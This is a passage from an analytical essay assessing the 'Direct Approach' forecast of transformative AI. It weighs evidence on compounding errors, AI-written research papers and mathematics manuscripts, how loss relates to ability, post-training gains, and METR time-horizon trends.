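Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that imitation can do better than the older analysis implies. That analysis counts wrong actions, whereas language models learn by minimising the logarithmic loss, which the scaling law predicts. With that loss, and with the same parameters used at every step, the gap between the model's performance and the expert's grows only in proportion to the length of the task. If the total reward for the task is fixed, the gap does not grow with length at all. These results assume an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, and a model that can represent the expert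 exactly. Writers vary, and Foster and colleagues prove that for experts who vary, the gap sometimes must grow with the square of the length, though this can be avoided under a condition that roughly means mistakes are recoverable. In their simplified experiments with language models, length made little difference, though the results were less clear than in their other tests.

A low enough loss also rules out compounding errors by itself. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any property that depends on the text alone, such as containing no fatal error, can differ between human papers and the model's by at most

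√(KL/2)

where KL is the KL divergence over the whole paper. In the worked example it is 122 nats, which gives a limit of 7.8. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so this guarantees nothing. To keep the difference below 10 percentage points, the divergence would have to fall to 0.02 nats per paper, which the refitted scaling law puts at about 10^50 FLOP. The forecast's weaker judge gives no such protection.

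Sinha and colleagues also tested compounding directly. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached. At every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and most of the models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that answered without first writing out their reasoning, was succeeding less than half the time.

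Part of the decline came from the models' own mistakes. The more wrong totals Sinha and colleagues planted in the record of earlier turns, the less accurate the models were on later turns, and larger models were no less prone to this. They suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue an error-filled record with more errors. This is close to the problem Ortega and colleagues describe, since the model uses its past output as a guide to what should come next.

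Models trained to reason before answering largely avoided the problem. DeepSeek-V3 could not do four additions in a single turn without writing out its reasoning, while R1, the reasoning version, did more than 100, and GPT-5 more than 2,100. These are 2025 models, so the exact limits are out of date. Reasoning fixed a problem that a larger model did not, which matters for the Direct Approach because the scaling law covers only the gains from larger models and more text.

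A system that makes errors can also succeed by finding and correcting them. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of systems that carry out long tasks, reports that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by rechecking it without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. In one comparison it cites, a model that was right 66 per cent of the time corrected 27 per cent of its errors, while one that was right 94 per cent of the time corrected only 17 per cent. The stronger model's errors were probably harder ones. These findings are another reason to expect faster progress on tasks where a test or proof checker can find the mistakes.

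### Research papers by AI systems

Computer science suits automated research because many of its experiments are programs that a model can run. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proposes ideas, writes and runs the code, plots the results and writes the paper. The team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from AI but not which ones. One paper scored 6.33 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned.

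People did much of the selecting. The system proposed about 40 ideas, and the team chose three, ran each one several times and submitted the best paper from each. Workshops also typically accept 60 to 80 per cent of submissions, compared with 20 to 30 per cent for the main programme of a leading conference.

When the team later examined the code behind the successful paper, they found an overlap of about 57 per cent between the training data and the test data. A model can do well on such a test by remembering the answers, so the results may be unreliable. The reviewers had asked for better justification and a wider range of experiments, but the criticisms that Yamada and colleagues report do not include the overlap. The system had run its experiments and nobody had committed fraud, yet the paper passed review with a serious fault that no one could have found by reading the text alone.

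In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that blind review is too unreliable to settle such questions. When NeurIPS, another leading conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on roughly a quarter. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones that were accepted.

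Kirgis and colleagues used better-informed judges. They gave the research question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions to an AI agent, a system that can use a computer and work through a long task by itself. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics processors. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the results as conference papers and gave one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

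The agents completed all the engineering. They read the literature, fixed faults in their computing environment and ran hundreds of experiments, although nearly all of the collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. Their early hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but they dropped them after small, weak tests and never went back to them. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of the budget for model use unspent.

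Criticism didn't help much either. AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the authors later raised, and the agents' own reviewing process never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed a different approach. A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same failings.

The study covers only two questions, the graders knew that AI had written the papers, and developers have since released stronger models. Still, the result fits Barnett's premise fairly well, because the research was poor and expert readers could tell that from the papers. But those readers were exceptionally well placed to judge it, and the workshop's reviewers, who lacked that advantage, missed a serious fault.

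### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

In pure mathematics, a correct proof is the result, whatever process produced it, so the premise that producing the output amounts to doing the work should be strongest there. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, written by an unreleased model, and withdrew three of them within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and affected two others. OpenAI also revised 14 more to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

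Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly concerned about the results without a Lean proof. Three of the 722 manuscripts have been withdrawn, but experts have not checked them all, so the true error rate could be much higher.

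The model's failure rate is also unclear. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Sutherland wants the company to publish the unsolved problems too. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

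Even when a computer has checked a proof, the written version can remain in doubt. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge compared the Lean version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof with the written one and found that they did not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, mathematicians were trying to follow a proof that the computer had not checked.

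Mathematicians also want to understand a proof so that they can use its methods elsewhere. One told Infobae's sources that he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Another found that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better than he had seen before. A manuscript like those the first mathematician described would fail the Direct Approach's test at once, yet it might contain a correct solution to an open problem. This is evidence that AI can do valuable work without producing text that passes for human, but not that producing such text is enough to do the work.

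### Deliverables and finished projects

Two benchmarks from 2025 test models on paid work outside research, with very different results. For OpenAI's *GDPval*, experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work. Other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's deliverable, such as a report or a spreadsheet, with a person's, without knowing which was which. At launch, they rated the best model's work as good as or better than the person's in 47.6 per cent of cases.

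The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects, including animation, architectural design and video production. Evaluators see the brief and the freelancer's work, and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equally good. At launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Much stronger systems have since replaced the ones behind both scores, so neither score shows what AI can do now. The gap between them is still informative, because the tests appeared within weeks of each other.

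Much of the gap comes from the choice of work. GDPval's tasks take a professional about seven hours on average and mostly result in office documents. The freelance projects took 29 hours on average and often involved several kinds of file that had to work together. GDPval also gives the model precise instructions and the material it needs, so the model doesn't have to find out what the client wants.

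Small differences in the quality of each part can compound into a large gap over a long project. Suppose a project has ten parts, and a model does each acceptably 70 per cent of the time. If the client rejects any project with a bad part, and the parts succeed or fail independently, the client accepts only 0.7^10, or 2.8 per cent, of the projects. A grader who compared the parts one at a time would find that the model usually did well.

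Of the two, GDPval is much closer to the Direct Approach's test, because an expert examines a piece of output without knowing who made it. The 2025 results suggest that a model can do well on such a test long before a client could give it the whole job.

### What lies outside the text

How much a forecast based on text leaves out depends on the kind of work:

| Work | What the text contains | What it leaves out |
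|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The whole proof | Which problems are worth solving, and whether others can use the answer |
| Software | The whole program | Whether it works in practice and anyone wants it |
| Laboratory science | A description of the results | The experiments |
| Management | Plans, memos and instructions | Decisions, negotiations and how people respond |
| Manual work | At most, instructions | Nearly everything |

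Software comes almost as close to the ideal case as mathematics, because the text is the product and a computer can test it. In laboratory science, a model could plan experiments and interpret the results, but someone or something would still have to carry out the experiments. Much of the research the Direct Approach uses as its example happens in laboratories. In management, a good plan achieves little if the staff ignore it.

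Barnett treated the step from capable reasoners to a transformed economy as a separate subject and did not try to defend it. He suggested combining his estimates with Tom Davidson's model of how automation speeds up growth. A commenter did this, using Barnett's central range of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP as the training requirement, and got dates from 2029 to 2044. But the combined forecast takes the compute requirement as given, so it still assumes that a model with that much training can do the work.

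Evidence from software suggests that more output need not bring a matching economic gain. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes Demirer, Musolff and Yang's finding that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise correspondingly.

One explanation is that writing code is only part of producing software. If AI made coding 2.8 times as fast and left everything else unchanged, a 30 per cent rise in releases would mean coding had taken up about 36 per cent of the work. Making coding instantaneous would then raise releases by only about 56 per cent, unless AI also sped up other tasks, such as testing, design and deciding what to build. The true share may be different, because the 180 per cent is an upper figure and some of the extra code may be of little use. Even if releases rose by that much, users would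 benefit only if they wanted the additional software.

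## Whether AI must imitate people before it can replace their work

Barnett and Besiroglu treat the ability to pass for human as sufficient for doing human work, but not necessary. For example, developers can build a superhuman Go program without solving the separate problem of imitating human play.

In arithmetic, doing a person's work can be much easier than imitating the person. Suppose a person gets nine in ten long multiplications right, and a judge has to tell that person's answers from a calculator's. The calculator is 1/0.9 times as likely as the person to give a correct answer, so after 22 correct answers in a row the odds are 10 to 1 that they came from the calculator. The calculator therefore has a k-performance of only 22 answers. A program that copied the person's mistakes would have a much higher k-performance, but it would be harder to build and less useful.

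### When an upper bound is informative

An upper bound on the compute required can rule out late dates but not early ones. In the central run of Epoch's simulation, effective compute passes 10^32 FLOP in 2031 and 10^40 FLOP in about 2053. A bound of 10^32 FLOP should therefore change the mind of someone who expects transformative AI in the 2060s, but even if every premise is true, a bound of 10^40 FLOP gives someone who already expects it in the 2040s no reason to revise that date.

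A forecaster who doubts the premises can still use the bound. Suppose she thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that all the premises are true, and that if they are, developers will be able to build transformative AI by 2031. If any premise is false, she relies on her other evidence and estimates a 30 per cent chance by that year. Her overall probability is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 58 per cent. Epoch's simulation instead treats the compute requirement as the amount that developers will actually need.

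A commenter on Barnett's 2023 personal forecast objected that Barnett was treating an upper bound as an overall forecast. The distribution of compute requirements he had linked to peaked at around 10^35 FLOP. The commenter thought this was far too high because it assumed developers would rely on imitating people when more efficient methods were available. GPT-4 had used about a hundred times as much compute as GPT-3, so reaching 10^35 FLOP would take five more jumps of that size. The commenter thought two jumps, to about 10^29 FLOP, were more reasonable.

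Barnett replied that the distribution was not his own view. Because it was an upper bound, he had taken a few orders of magnitude off it to get his central estimate of 10^32 FLOP. He added that this estimate counted effective compute, by which GPT-4 was plausibly a thousand times ahead of GPT-3, so it was only 2.3 more jumps of that size away.

This is a good defence of Barnett's own forecast, but it supports the dates on Epoch's page less well, because they depend on the unexplained compression by 5/7. The remaining disagreement is also smaller than it looks, since the central run passes 10^29 FLOP in 2027 and 10^32 FLOP in 2031, only four years later.

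### Whether loss predicts ability

Barnett and Besiroglu had not tested their method against data, and they asked for research on how loss relates to benchmark scores. Several groups have since done such research.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found a close link. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size and however much text they had seen. On eight of the sets, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which covered examination questions and mathematical word problems, models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token. (This figure is not comparable with Chinchilla's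 1.94, because the text and the tokens were different.)

A small change in loss per token can greatly change a model's probability of giving a particular answer, because the losses add up over the whole answer. If the loss on a ten-token answer averages 0.5 nats per token, the answer's probability is e^−5, or 0.7 per cent. At 0.3 nats per token it is e^−3, or 5 per cent. This cannot fully explain the sudden improvements, though, because Du and colleagues found the same threshold when they used smoother measures than right-or-wrong scoring.

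All of these models had learned from the same text. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, examined what happens when the text changes. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training, and measured the loss on both general text and the correct answers to test questions. The two losses followed the formula

task loss ≈ K × (general loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

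where E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that models trained on a given collection of text can reach on general text and on the task. K and κ are fitted constants. Model size and architecture made little difference to the curve, but changing the training text shifted it substantially.

This matters to the forecast because a model that reaches the lowest possible loss on general text still has a loss of E₂ on the task, and E₂ depends on the model's training text. A model could imitate web pages perfectly and remain mediocre at science, which makes the bound less secure. A developer who chose better text could also get more scientific ability at the same general loss, which makes the bound looser.

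*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) shows that the choice of text used to measure loss can change which training data looks better. It reanalyses models that other researchers had trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. The RedPajama models seemed to become good at answering questions in conversation sooner when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models seemed to do so when it was measured on computer code. Of 46 tasks from the same earlier study, only 18 (39 per cent) showed smooth, predictable improvement. On the rest, scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse, changed direction or jumped suddenly.

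Work from 2026 is also divided on the link between loss and task performance. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) supports the link, reporting that models of different sizes, trained with different ways of stretching a limited supply of text, all fell on a single curve of loss against task performance. But its models scored close to zero on the harder tasks, such as mathematics and programming, so the researchers instead measured how well the models predicted the correct answers. For those tasks, the result shows that one kind of text prediction tracks another. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that accuracy on individual tasks varied a great deal from one checkpoint to the next, while averages over eight tasks were easier to interpret.

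Other experiments held the training text fixed and still found cases where a model with lower loss performed worse. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in weight decay, a training setting that keeps parameters small, then trained them further on reasoning tasks. Models with lower loss before the further training usually did better after it, but in three of the five groups some did worse. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), a wide model with 64 layers had clearly lower loss than a narrow one with 256 layers but did slightly worse on the tests.

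Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, still rely on the assumption that models trained on the same data will have the same abilities if they have the same loss, even when nobody can predict those abilities in advance. This is compatible with the 39 per cent figure, because two models can lie on the same curve even if the curve is too irregular to extrapolate. The exceptions from the other two experiments suggest that the assumption is a good approximation for models of similar design, and that small differences in loss mean little.

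None of this refutes the upper bound, which requires only that a low enough loss guarantees ability. It does weaken one of the method's advantages over Bio Anchors. Barnett and Besiroglu hoped that interim results would test their forecast, but if many abilities improve irregularly, a surprising score from a mid-sized model is weak evidence of how much larger models will perform.

### Gains that do not lower the loss

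A developer can also make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text. Suppose that people writing about a hard question answer it correctly once in 100 times, and that a model imitates them perfectly. Its reducible loss is zero, and it gets the question right 1 per cent of the time. If the developer has a program that can recognise a correct answer, the model can try repeatedly. In 300 independent attempts, it has a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one correct answer, with no change to its parameters or its loss.

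The developer could instead use reinforcement learning, which makes answers that earn a reward more likely. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) explains that this training starts with a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and penalises large departures from that model. The base model already produces good answers occasionally, so it does not have to discover them from nothing.

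Suppose the training raises the model's success rate from 1 to 95 per cent. Its loss on human answers to the question then rises by

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.95) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.05) ≈ 2.9 nats per answer

The training has made the model far more useful but worse at predicting people. It has also made the model worse by the standard of k-performance, because the model is now much easier to identify. A single correct answer is 95 times as likely to come from the model as from a person.

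*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect such gains. Coverage is the probability that a base model gives to high-quality answers, and it determines whether post-training or repeated attempts can succeed. The paper shows that learning to predict text improves coverage, and that coverage can become good sooner than the loss does. This makes sense because a mathematical result may have many valid proofs. To get a low loss, a model has to predict the wording of the proof that someone wrote, but to solve the problem it can produce any proof that works.

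Reasoning for longer at the time of use also raises a model's ability without changing its loss. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, models that reasoned first kept running totals for far longer. Reasoning also takes far less compute than training. In the worked example, the model performs about 2.5 × 10^17 operations to write a paper. Thinking for a thousand times as long would take 2.5 × 10^20 operations, less than a hundred-millionth of its training compute. Under the refitted scaling law, halving the model's reducible loss would take about 50 times the training compute.

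Experiments confirm that post-training makes models worse at predicting what people write. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. The feedback-trained models were worse at predicting all nine collections of text, including conversations of the kind their training was meant to improve. They were still worse after the researchers trained both kinds of model further on the text in question.

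Li and colleagues think the trained models plan their answers by committing to certain phrases. When the researchers asked a model the same question 100 times, the most common ten-word sequence appeared in about 60 of its answers on average. Committing to phrases helps a model keep a long answer coherent, but predicting arbitrary text requires allowing for everything that might come next. Li and colleagues suspect that any system that acts towards a goal will face this trade-off. If they are right, the most capable systems may never be the best at imitating people.

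Reasoning training has a similar effect. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predicted nearly 26 million responses by 208,000 participants in psychology experiments. In one experiment, participants decided whether strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" were English words. Base models nearly always predicted the responses better than their post-trained versions, including versions trained to reason.

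The average differences were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models, but they are growing. Among instruction-trained models in Alibaba's Qwen family, the gap rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models improved. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up human biases and shortcuts from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. Training can also have the opposite effect. Centaur, which Binz and colleagues had earlier trained on people's responses, became better at predicting such responses in new experiments.

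The same shift appears in writing. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), Anand, Singh and colleagues had base and post-trained models continue the same human-written openings. The detector Pangram flagged 98.5 per cent of the post-trained models' continuations but only 9.2 per cent of the base models'. A base model also came closest to human style in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025). Detectors can still distinguish base-model text from human writing, though. In *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025), a detector trained on examples from the same models reached 97 per cent accuracy on base-model text.

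### Day-long tasks and hard mathematics

If imitation is an inefficient way to gain ability, AI systems should be able to do difficult work well before their text could pass for an expert's. Two measures of recent progress suggest this is happening.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task a system can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length at which a system succeeds half the time. These are some of the results from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and its later updates:

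| Model | Date | Time horizon at 50 per cent success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The last figures are rough. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction in March 2026 lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Even so, the horizon grew at least 200-fold in three years.

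The Direct Approach implies much slower progress at imitation. In the central run, effective compute grows about a thousandfold between 2023 and 2026. Under the refitted scaling law, this raises k-performance only 3.4-fold, from about 1,500 tokens to 5,000 for a judge with a slowdown factor of 53. The true growth in compute could be larger or smaller, but another tenfold increase would raise k-performance by only a further 50 per cent.

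Progress in mathematics has been even faster. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's set of mathematics problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5 per cent at the launch in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 per cent in September 2026. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the problems in between and reduced their number from 50 to 43, but these changes cannot plausibly explain most of the rise. At the central run's rate of growth, 14 months of extra compute and better algorithms would lower the reducible loss by little more than a third.

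These gains in mathematics are consistent with the upper bound, which allows AI to become capable with less compute. They also suggest that the bound is loose, but they can't show how loose until someone measures the slowdown factor for mathematicians. Suppose a solution to a hard problem takes 3,000 tokens to write. Under the refitted scaling law with a slowdown factor of 10, a model needs about 10^31 FLOP to write one that passes for a mathematician's. That is hundreds of times more than the central run reaches in 2026, so the bound would be very loose. With a factor of 53, the model needs only about 10^27 FLOP, which the central run has already passed.

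Mathematics and software are also the fields where post-training should help most, because a computer can check many of the answers. Imitation may be less wasteful in fields where nobody can easily tell good work from bad.

### Extrapolating task length instead of loss

Some forecasters now extrapolate METR's time horizons. Like the Direct Approach, this method extends a measured trend to a length the forecaster considers sufficient, but the two methods measure different things.

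| | Loss | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | How well a model predicts human text | How long a task a system can complete |
| What the trend follows | Training compute | Release dates |
| Gains from post-training and reasoning | Left out | Included |
| Delay if the required length is ten times greater | About six years | 10 to 21 months |
| Assumption about real work | A convincing text shows that its author can do the work | Jobs resemble the test tasks |

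A tenfold longer required horizon raises the Direct Approach's compute requirement by 5.6 orders of magnitude. At ninefold growth a year, developers need about six years to make that up, and longer once spending levels off. METR estimated in January 2026 that time horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, or 10 to 21 months at those rates. A forecaster who extrapolates time horizons can therefore be badly wrong about the length required and still get roughly the right date, if the trend continues.

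At the faster rate, the time horizon grows from 16 hours in March 2026 to a working month (167 hours) in early 2027 and a working year (2,000 hours) in late 2027. At the slower rate, it reaches those lengths in early 2028 and at the end of 2029. These dates depend on the trend continuing, and a trend plotted against time can't be used to anticipate a slowdown. If developers stopped increasing their spending, the Direct Approach would immediately predict slower progress, but the time-horizon forecast would stay the same until new results came in.

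A system that succeeds half the time is also a poor replacement for a worker. If errors are equally likely at every moment and the system cannot correct them, a horizon of 16 hours at 50 per cent success shrinks to about 5 hours at 80 per cent and 14 minutes at 99 per cent. Real systems do correct some errors, and a user who can easily check the results may accept a lower success rate.

The largest gap is between the tasks and real jobs. A test task comes with clear instructions and a way to score the result, while many jobs involve working out what needs doing and whether it went well. Kirgis and colleagues' research agents, for example, were much better at engineering than at judging which ideas to pursue. Time horizons measure work more directly than loss does, because the system has to act and get a result. But a forecaster still has to assume that success on easily scored tasks carries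 over to those that are harder to score.

### The authors' later views

After publishing his forecast in 2023, Barnett became slightly more doubtful that transformative AI would arrive this century because of a paper by Erdil and Besiroglu. After reading about the capacity of chip factories, he also came to think that computing power was more likely to expand rapidly, with perhaps a training run of 10^28 FLOP before 2026 or 10^30 FLOP before 2030.

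He also separated the training of a capable system from its economic effects. He thought it at least somewhat likely that developers would train something close to AGI within four years. After that, he expected 6 to 12 months of further training and safety tests, then one to three years for hardware to be built and for people to adapt their work.

By 2025, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil were at Mechanize, a company that makes training tasks for AI developers. There they proposed training AI by having it replicate existing software. A model receives a description of a program and has to write one that does the same things, and automatic tests compare the behaviour of the two. Mechanize stands to earn money from this proposal if developers decide they need many more such tasks.

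The proposal is a clear example of the more efficient methods that the upper bound allows for. The model earns its reward when its program works, even if the code looks nothing like a person's. In 2023, by contrast, Barnett and Besiroglu illustrated programming ability with a model whose code resembled the projects on GitHub in every relevant way.

Part of the older idea remains, because the copy must still behave indistinguishably from the original. A program can pass every test and still fail in a situation the tests don't cover, so the result depends on the quality of the tests, just as k-performance depends on the judge. Replicating software also doesn't involve deciding what to build, because someone has already decided that.
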